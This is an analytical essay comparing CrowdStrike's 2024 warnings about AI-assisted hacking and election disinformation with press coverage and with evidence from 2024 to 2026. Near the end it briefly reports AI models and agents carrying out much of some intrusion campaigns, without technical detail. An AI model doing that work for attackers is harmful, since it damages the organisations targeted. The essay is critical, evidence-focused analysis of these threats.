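| AI in intrusions during 2023 | "rarely observed" | MeriTalk: an "unprecedented surge" in foreign adversaries using stolen logins, cloud gaps and AI |
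| SCATTERED SPIDER's script | The group "likely relied on an LLM" to write it | VentureBeat: the group used AI "to launch attacks" on financial companies |
| Chinese campaign of September 2023 | "likely reliant" on AI images | VentureBeat: the campaign "successfully used gen AI" |
| Russian operations against the US and EU | Russia will "likely" run them | Nextgov: Russian operations "will likely increase" |

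Every change in the table makes the claim stronger. CrowdStrike shares the blame for the first, because its "massively democratized" claim comes just before the hedge. Landi quoted from both sentences and dropped the "potentially". Even in its press release, CrowdStrike had been more careful on this point, writing that attackers were "seeking to abuse" AI to lower the barrier, which leaves open whether they succeeded.

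MeriTalk's account departed furthest from the press release. The release described a "surge" in the use of stolen logins, and Meyers called stealthy operations "unprecedented". MeriTalk combined the two words and applied them to AI as well. It also wrote that the attackers had focused on US infrastructure, which is not in the release. Perhaps the reporter misread the headline, "Cloud Infrastructure Under Attack".

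VentureBeat's item on AI was about nation-state attackers, but its first example was SCATTERED SPIDER, a criminal gang. CrowdStrike reported that the gang had already broken into the one company involved when it ran the script. VentureBeat also presented FraudGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, as one of the first AI attack tools, but did not mention CrowdStrike's finding that criminals' own AI tools were often scams.

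Nextgov drew a similar unsupported conclusion about criminals. CrowdStrike said in its press release that criminals and state-linked groups had "numerous opportunities" to disrupt elections or sway voters. Nextgov wrote that both "will be attempting" to spread disinformation. The full report contains no forecast that criminals would do so.

### What reporters left out and what they added

CRN reported little evidence of AI helping attackers in 2023, quoting the report's "rarely observed" sentence under the heading "GenAI Myths Vs. Reality". TIME, PA, VentureBeat, SiliconANGLE, Nextgov and MeriTalk all left this finding out. It was in neither the press release nor the executive summary, so a reporter working only from those would have missed it.

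SiliconANGLE's paragraph on AI and its quotation from Meyers came almost word for word from the press release. Landi printed Meyers's prepared statement in full, including its advice to buy a platform. CXO Insight Middle East's *From Breakout to Breach in Under Three Minutes* (2024) reused the release's headline and opening. The stories by PA, VentureBeat, SiliconANGLE, Nextgov and MeriTalk quoted no expert from outside CrowdStrike on the report's findings.

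Some reporters added useful context. Landi mentioned the likely British election, which CrowdStrike's map of the year's votes left out, and Elon Musk's dismissal of content moderators at X. Nextgov mentioned a pending Supreme Court case over whether federal agencies could contact social media companies about false posts.

Bergengruen obtained figures from another security company, Trellix, which had counted 1,758 malicious detections in Taiwan on 11 January and more than 4,300 the next day, the eve of the election. Trellix found the timing suspicious. But the figures don't involve AI, so they support a warning about hackers and elections, though not the one in TIME's headline.

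TIME consulted AI experts for a video it published two days later. One had asked the main commercial chatbots about elections, and all of them gave some wrong answers, which is a risk even without an attacker. The video also covered the danger that candidates could dismiss genuine recordings as fake.

*Deepfakes in an election year* (Ong, 2024), a CNBC story of 13 March about Asia, gave the fullest outside comment. Only one sentence in it came from CrowdStrike's report. That sentence, which said China, Russia and Iran were "highly likely" to spread disinformation, closely follows the press release. Ong's main example was an AI-made video of Suharto, the late Indonesian president, endorsing his old party. It drew 4.7 million views on X, although viewers who knew he was dead could tell the endorsement was not genuine.

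Simon Chesterman of AI Singapore, a national research programme, told Ong that interference by a major power would probably matter more than local parties "playing around on the margins", but he expected most deepfakes to come from within the country holding the election. Carol Soon of Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies said the possible sources included opposition parties and political extremists. CrowdStrike, which tracks foreign and criminal hackers, had mentioned domestic partisans in one sentence of its election forecast.

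Meyers told Ong that a deepfake can influence people who want to believe it "even if they know in their heart it's not true". He also proposed a bipartisan non-profit that would check suspicious material sent in by the public. His remark about deepfakes weakens the case for this proposal, since a checking service is of little use to people who already know a video is false.

### Martin Lee's objection

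No outside expert directly criticised CrowdStrike's report in this coverage. SiliconANGLE came closest, remarking dryly that any report on cybersecurity in 2023 would mention generative AI. In May 2024, Martin Lee, technical lead at Cisco's Talos, raised a broader objection, telling CNBC that the threat deepfakes posed to democracy may be "overblown". NBC New York also carried the story, which doesn't mention CrowdStrike. Neither Meyers nor the company seems to have replied.

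Lee's best argument was that making content is probably not what limits attackers. If an operation's main difficulty is getting people to notice and trust its message, cheaper content won't help it much. The Iranian emails and video of 2020 fit this view, as does Kramer's budget, less than a third of which went to the recording. The argument is weaker for small groups that lack writers or translators, because making content may be what limits them.

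Lee also said that people can often recognise machine-made content "when viewed objectively". The story gave the example of pictures in which someone has more than two hands. This argument is less convincing, because developers can fix such flaws and voters don't usually view political material objectively. Even according to the story, fake voices are harder to spot, and the New Hampshire call used one.

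Lee, who works for Cisco Talos, added on its podcast *How much has AI helped bad actors who spread disinformation?* that false text posts are more dangerous than deepfake video or audio. That is a reason to worry less about fake videos, but not necessarily about AI, since language models write text. CrowdStrike's forecast, which was about AI tools producing "deceptive but convincing narratives", covered text too.

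Matt Calkins, who runs the software company Appian, told CNBC in the same story that AI would become a more dangerous disinformation tool once people trusted it with information about themselves. Lee agreed that AI would make fake content easier to produce. So he could have accepted CrowdStrike's written forecast that adversaries would use AI against elections in 2024 and still rejected Meyers's suggestion to TIME that it could be a "huge factor".

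## How the warnings compare with events from 2024 to 2026

Foreign operators used AI against elections in 2024, as CrowdStrike had forecast. Meyers had told TIME that AI could be a "huge factor", but researchers who reviewed those elections found no good evidence that it changed a national result.

CrowdStrike gave no source for its Taiwanese example, but later evidence supported it. Carr and Köhler (2024) report in *AI-pocalypse Now?*, an analysis for the Munich Security Conference, that Microsoft traced an operation in Taiwan to China and called it the first case it had confirmed of a state using AI-made material to influence a foreign election. They add that the deception soon came to light.

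CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report* describes a larger operation called Green Cicada, in which more than 5,000 fake accounts on X, probably run with a Chinese-language model, amplified divisive subjects before the US presidential election. CrowdStrike took the case from other companies' research and did not report how many real people saw the posts. According to the foreword, AI helped groups tied to China, Russia and Iran run influence operations "to disrupt elections", but the AI chapter gives no Iranian example and identifies no election that such an operation disrupted.

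### What the election reviews counted

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms during 2024's major elections (Clegg, 2024, *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections*). That total appears to include misinformation on every subject. If a fifth of it was political, AI's share of political misinformation could have been as high as 5%. That would still be small, but fact-checkers review only some posts and may not recognise AI-written text.

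Meta also removed about 20 covert influence operations in 2024 and found that such networks had made "only incremental" gains in productivity and content from AI. Most of the networks it has disrupted struggled to attract real followers. Meta had an interest in reporting that its defences worked, and it could not see everything. Clegg noted that some operations had moved to platforms with fewer safeguards. He also noted that fake videos about the US election, which American intelligence linked to Russia, had appeared on X and Telegram.

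For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 entries in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They judged that 39 involved no deceptive intent. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice, for instance, openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. They estimated that each of the other 39 would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to reproduce without AI, using actors or ordinary editing software.

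The cost estimate is persuasive for a single video or recording. It is less informative about an operation like Green Cicada, where any saving would come from writing for thousands of accounts every day. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database is small and may have many gaps, but they cite separate evidence that cruder fakes were far more common. The News Literacy Project, which documented false claims about the US election, found crude edits and miscaptioned material seven times as often as AI-made content.

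The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, confirmed 16 viral AI fakes during the British general election, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024), and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to Europarabct. The US campaign had far more, but CETaS still called the volume moderate, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024).

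In an earlier count, CETaS found AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections. King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* (2024) makes clear that the 112 included votes still to come in 2024, so 19 was a minimum for the final count.

CETaS told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that it had found "no conclusive evidence" that AI fakes had a meaningful effect on any election result in 2024. Its researcher explained that the fakes were few compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who saw them often already agreed with the message (Stockwell, *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*). He did find other harms, including voters who could no longer tell whether material was genuine and pornographic deepfakes of female politicians. One British candidate received abuse after a rumour spread that he did not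 exist, because his profile picture looked AI-edited.

None of these reviews compared the votes of people who had seen AI fakes with those of similar people who had not, so they make a large effect unlikely but can't rule out a small one, which might matter in a close race. Even the biggest false stories of the US campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, did not depend on AI, as the security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact for *Not the AI election*.

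Researchers disagree about why AI mattered so little. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that reaching a receptive audience is the difficult part, much as Martin Lee had argued in May 2024. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) instead points to the legal and reputational risks of deception, because of which influencers, political consultants and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious or use it to promote someone. If those risks are the main restraint, hackers working for foreign governments have less reason to hold back, because they seldom worry about being sued.

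### Romania's annulled election

Romania is the hardest case to reconcile with these reviews, because a court there threw out an election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December, after the president declassified intelligence documents about a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu.

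The Romanian court's ruling mentioned artificial intelligence along with other digital technologies and undeclared campaign money, but the court did not identify an AI-made video or explain what AI had contributed. The documents described coordinated accounts and paid influencers, neither of which requires generative AI. TikTok's recommendation system is AI in a broader sense, but CrowdStrike's warning was about software that makes deceptive content. The Romanian case is very weak evidence for that warning, though it is a reason to take covert online promotion seriously.

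### Elections in 2025 and 2026

The use of AI against elections continued. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* describes a pro-Russian propagandist who used AI in 2024 and 2025 to make videos and convincing news websites for campaigns aimed at US and German elections. CrowdStrike again gave no audience figures. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, lists newer problems in the 2025 elections, including attempts to lower turnout and to plant false information where chatbots would repeat it.

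In *Cyber threats to Canada's democratic process* (2025), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security judged that disinformation or AI-enabled activity was "very unlikely" to fundamentally undermine Canada's next general election. The report defines "very unlikely" as a chance of roughly 10–30%. The agency expected the threat to later elections to grow.

Better evidence that AI can persuade came from experiments. Newsweek's *Why Chatbots Could Influence the Next Election* (2025) reported, based on research in *Nature*, that conversations with chatbots measurably changed voters' preferences during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. CrowdStrike's 2024 argument had no evidence that AI-made propaganda changed anyone's mind, and these experiments fill part of that gap. But their participants had agreed to take part, while a foreign operator would first have to get voters to talk to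 its chatbot.

Comparing deepfake use in later elections with 2024 is difficult because much of the counting relies on news coverage. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* notes that comprehensive figures for deepfakes in the 2025 elections do not exist, partly because press coverage had fallen. Any count for the US midterms of November 2026 will face the same problem. If journalists stop reporting deepfakes because they are no longer new, a database built from news stories will record fewer of them even while their use grows.

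### Did AI cause the rise in voice phishing?

The evidence on hacking is harder to interpret, partly because CrowdStrike attributed changes to AI in its publicity that it did not attribute to AI in its reports. In a February 2025 press release, CrowdStrike (2025) wrote that AI-driven phishing and impersonation had "fueled" a 442% rise in voice phishing between the first and second halves of 2024. In voice phishing, an intruder telephones employees and talks them into giving access.

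The percentage matches the monthly counts in the full report, which show that CrowdStrike's hunters detected 49 such intrusions from January to June and 266 from July to December. But the numbers are small enough that a few busy gangs could have caused much of the increase, and December alone accounted for 93 cases.

The report's pages on these intrusions describe people making phone calls. In most campaigns, the callers pretended to be IT support. Some gangs first flooded the target's inbox with spam so that they could offer to fix the problem. Criminals also advertised on forums for English-speaking callers, which suggests that software was not making the calls. CrowdStrike attributed the move towards tricking people partly to better security software on customers' machines, and did not mention AI in this discussion.

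The AI chapter does include fraudsters who copied executives' faces or voices. In February 2024, one such fraud led a company to transfer $25.6 million. But CrowdStrike did not connect these frauds to the 315 intrusions. AI may have helped some callers research their targets or prepare what to say, but the word "fueled" would need support from at least an estimate of how many calls involved AI. CrowdStrike's companion page, *How adversaries are using GenAI for information and computer network operations*, called attackers' use of AI "largely iterative and experimental".

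Voice phishing has kept growing. Intrusions using it doubled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to *CrowdStrike report* (Shilovsky, 2026), an interview with Meyers for SecurityBrief. This shows that the method works for criminals, whether or not they use AI.

### AI and unskilled attackers after 2024

In 2024 CrowdStrike claimed that AI had "massively democratized" attacks, but its 2025 forecast was much more cautious about novices. The company expected technically capable attackers to be best placed to use AI, while less sophisticated ones would "likely not fully exploit" it. In April 2024, for example, someone probably used AI to write an attack on a flaw in a widely used security gateway, and others rushed to reuse AI-written attacks of this kind, but the program did not work.

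A year later, the 2026 edition reported that less skilled attackers were using AI to do things they would otherwise have lacked the knowledge to do, which is the lower barrier CrowdStrike had predicted. But CrowdStrike added that these attackers often made mistakes because they could not recognise errors in the model's output. For example, two ransomware programs shared encryption flaws typical of code from WormGPT, a model sold to criminals. CrowdStrike thought moderately resourced groups probably benefited most, and named PUNK SPIDER, a ransomware gang to which it attributed 198 intrusions in 2025.

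Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported the clearest case of a novice gaining a new ability. In August 2025 it described someone in Britain who sold ransomware and apparently could not have built its essential parts without Claude. Like OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic could examine the requests users sent to its models. The case shows that AI enabled someone to make and market a criminal product, but it does not show how much damage the buyers did.

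Most of the other documented cases involve groups that already knew how to break in:

| Group or campaign | What AI did | Effect on the attackers' abilities |
|---|---|---|
| PUNK SPIDER, 2025 | Wrote scripts for stealing logins and destroying evidence | Helped an experienced gang with familiar work |
| FRANTIC TIGER, 2025 | Probably helped build malware in unfamiliar file formats | Extended an existing group's range |
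| FANCY BEAR, 2025 | Generated commands for malware aimed at Ukraine's government | No meaningful gain, in CrowdStrike's judgment |
| Campaign described by Anthropic, November 2025 | Did 80–90% of the tasks in attacks on about 30 organisations | Replaced much of the human labour |

The last row comes from CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026*, which adds that some of the attempted break-ins succeeded. The model carried out most of the operation itself, which goes beyond the advice and scripts of 2023. CrowdStrike wrote in early 2026 that attackers had not yet adopted such methods at scale.

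CrowdStrike's most prominent AI figure that year was an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", meaning groups known to use AI, whether or not they used it in each attack. If one of these groups carried out 100 attacks in 2024 and 189 in 2025, its attacks rose by 89% even if it used AI in only five of them. CrowdStrike (2026) changed this to "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%" in the subheading of its press release. The company did not publish the number of attacks or explain how it treated groups that began using AI during the period. The figure therefore can't show whether AI led these groups to attack more often or whether groups that attacked often were more likely to adopt AI.

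### Breakout times after 2023

The average breakout time for criminals kept falling. CrowdStrike's later editions continue the series as follows:

| Year | Average breakout time | Fastest case | Malware-free share of detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes | not given | 62% |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | not given | 71% |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | 2 minutes 7 seconds | 75% |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | 51 seconds | 79% |
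| 2025 | 29 minutes | 27 seconds | 82% |

CrowdStrike described the latest change as a 65% increase in speed, which means the average time fell by 40%. It had fallen by 26% in 2023 and 23% in 2024. Attackers therefore seem to have sped up more sharply in 2025, while they were becoming more skilled at using AI.

CrowdStrike wrote in its 2026 press release that average breakout time had fallen "as AI accelerated attacks". The report's own page on breakout time does not attribute the fall to AI. The fall also began before ChatGPT, released at the end of November 2022, could have contributed much. AI might still explain why the fall became steeper, but testing that would require separate averages for intrusions with and without AI, which CrowdStrike has not published.

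Voice phishing is another possible explanation. An intruder who enters through a remote support session has to act before the employee hangs up. In one 2024 case, the gang CURLY SPIDER took less than four minutes to talk its way in and create an account it could use to return. CrowdStrike's description of the attack doesn't mention any use of AI.

That case would not count towards the average breakout time, because the intruder never moved to a second machine. The definition of breakout time has stayed the same, but it may cover a shrinking share of what criminals do. Some now steal data directly from the first computer, and others work in cloud services or on machines without CrowdStrike's sensor. Like the 2024 edition, the later ones also don't give a median or the number of cases measured.

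### Stolen access and the cloud

The full reports always give the malware-free figure as a share of detections, so it can be compared from year to year. In the 2025 press release, CrowdStrike instead described the 79% as a share of "attacks to gain initial access", as it had done with the previous year's figure. The share rose by four points in 2024 and three in 2025, about the same pace as in 2023. In an interview with SiliconANGLE (2025), Meyers explained this shift without reference to AI, saying that attackers moved to stolen identities and unmonitored devices when defenders strengthened their protection.

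Access brokers' advertisements rose by 50% to 4,486 in 2024. They were still concentrated in a few months, with 37% appearing in May and December.

The cloud figures, by contrast, cover a different category each year, so they cannot be compounded into a cumulative rise. CrowdStrike reported a 75% rise in all cloud intrusions for 2023, a 26% rise in "new and unattributed" ones for 2024, and a 37% rise in "cloud-conscious" ones for 2025.

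The measure changed in 2024 to leave out known groups, including SCATTERED SPIDER, whose share of all cloud intrusions fell from 30% to 13%. The published 26% increase is therefore compatible with almost no overall growth in cloud intrusions. For every 100 cloud intrusions in 2023, 70 came from attackers other than SCATTERED SPIDER. If those 70 grew by 26%, they would have become about 88, and if those 88 were 87% of the new total, the total was about 101. This is a rough estimate, because intrusions by other known groups may have grown faster or slower than 26%.

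The 30% figure also suggests that SCATTERED SPIDER played a larger role in 2023 than it first appeared. The 2024 edition attributed 29% of "total cases" to the group, which seemed to mean cloud-conscious cases. If it meant all cloud intrusions, as the 2025 wording suggests, the group was responsible for about 50 of every 175 cases instead of 18. Those 50 could account for the whole increase in cloud-conscious intrusions, as CrowdStrike had implied, if most of them were cloud-conscious.

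### What Meyers has said since

Meyers's statements about AI and hacking have become stronger. In February 2026 he called the situation "an AI arms race" and described breakout time as "the clearest signal" of how intrusion had changed. In August, when CrowdStrike published its next threat hunting report, he said AI was "now embedded in modern adversary operations" (CrowdStrike, 2026).

In its August figures, the company reported that possible threats triggered by AI agents had grown at 2.5 times the rate of those triggered by humans. Shilovsky instead compared totals, writing that agents triggered 2.5 times as many detections as people did. He also explained that the figure reflects companies' own use of coding assistants and other agents, so it does not measure how many attackers use AI.

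His most specific evidence came in September, at CrowdStrike's annual conference. Meyers said his team had tracked about 26 adversaries using AI agents in the previous 30 days, more than in the year before that. He said one agent used by VAULT PANDA, a Chinese group, had issued 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, about one every three seconds, while his team watched it "learn in real time" (SiliconANGLE's *Agentic AI is compressing attacker intrusion timelines to minutes*, 2026). CrowdStrike sponsored the coverage, and Meyers did not say how his team identifies an agent. But because the analysts saw the agent at work, this is much more direct evidence than the falling average that AI speeds up intrusions, although it concerns a capable state-linked group rather than novices.

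Meyers did not mention his 2024 election warning in the statements CrowdStrike issued with its 2025 and 2026 reports, and neither of the articles from August and September 2026 mentions elections.
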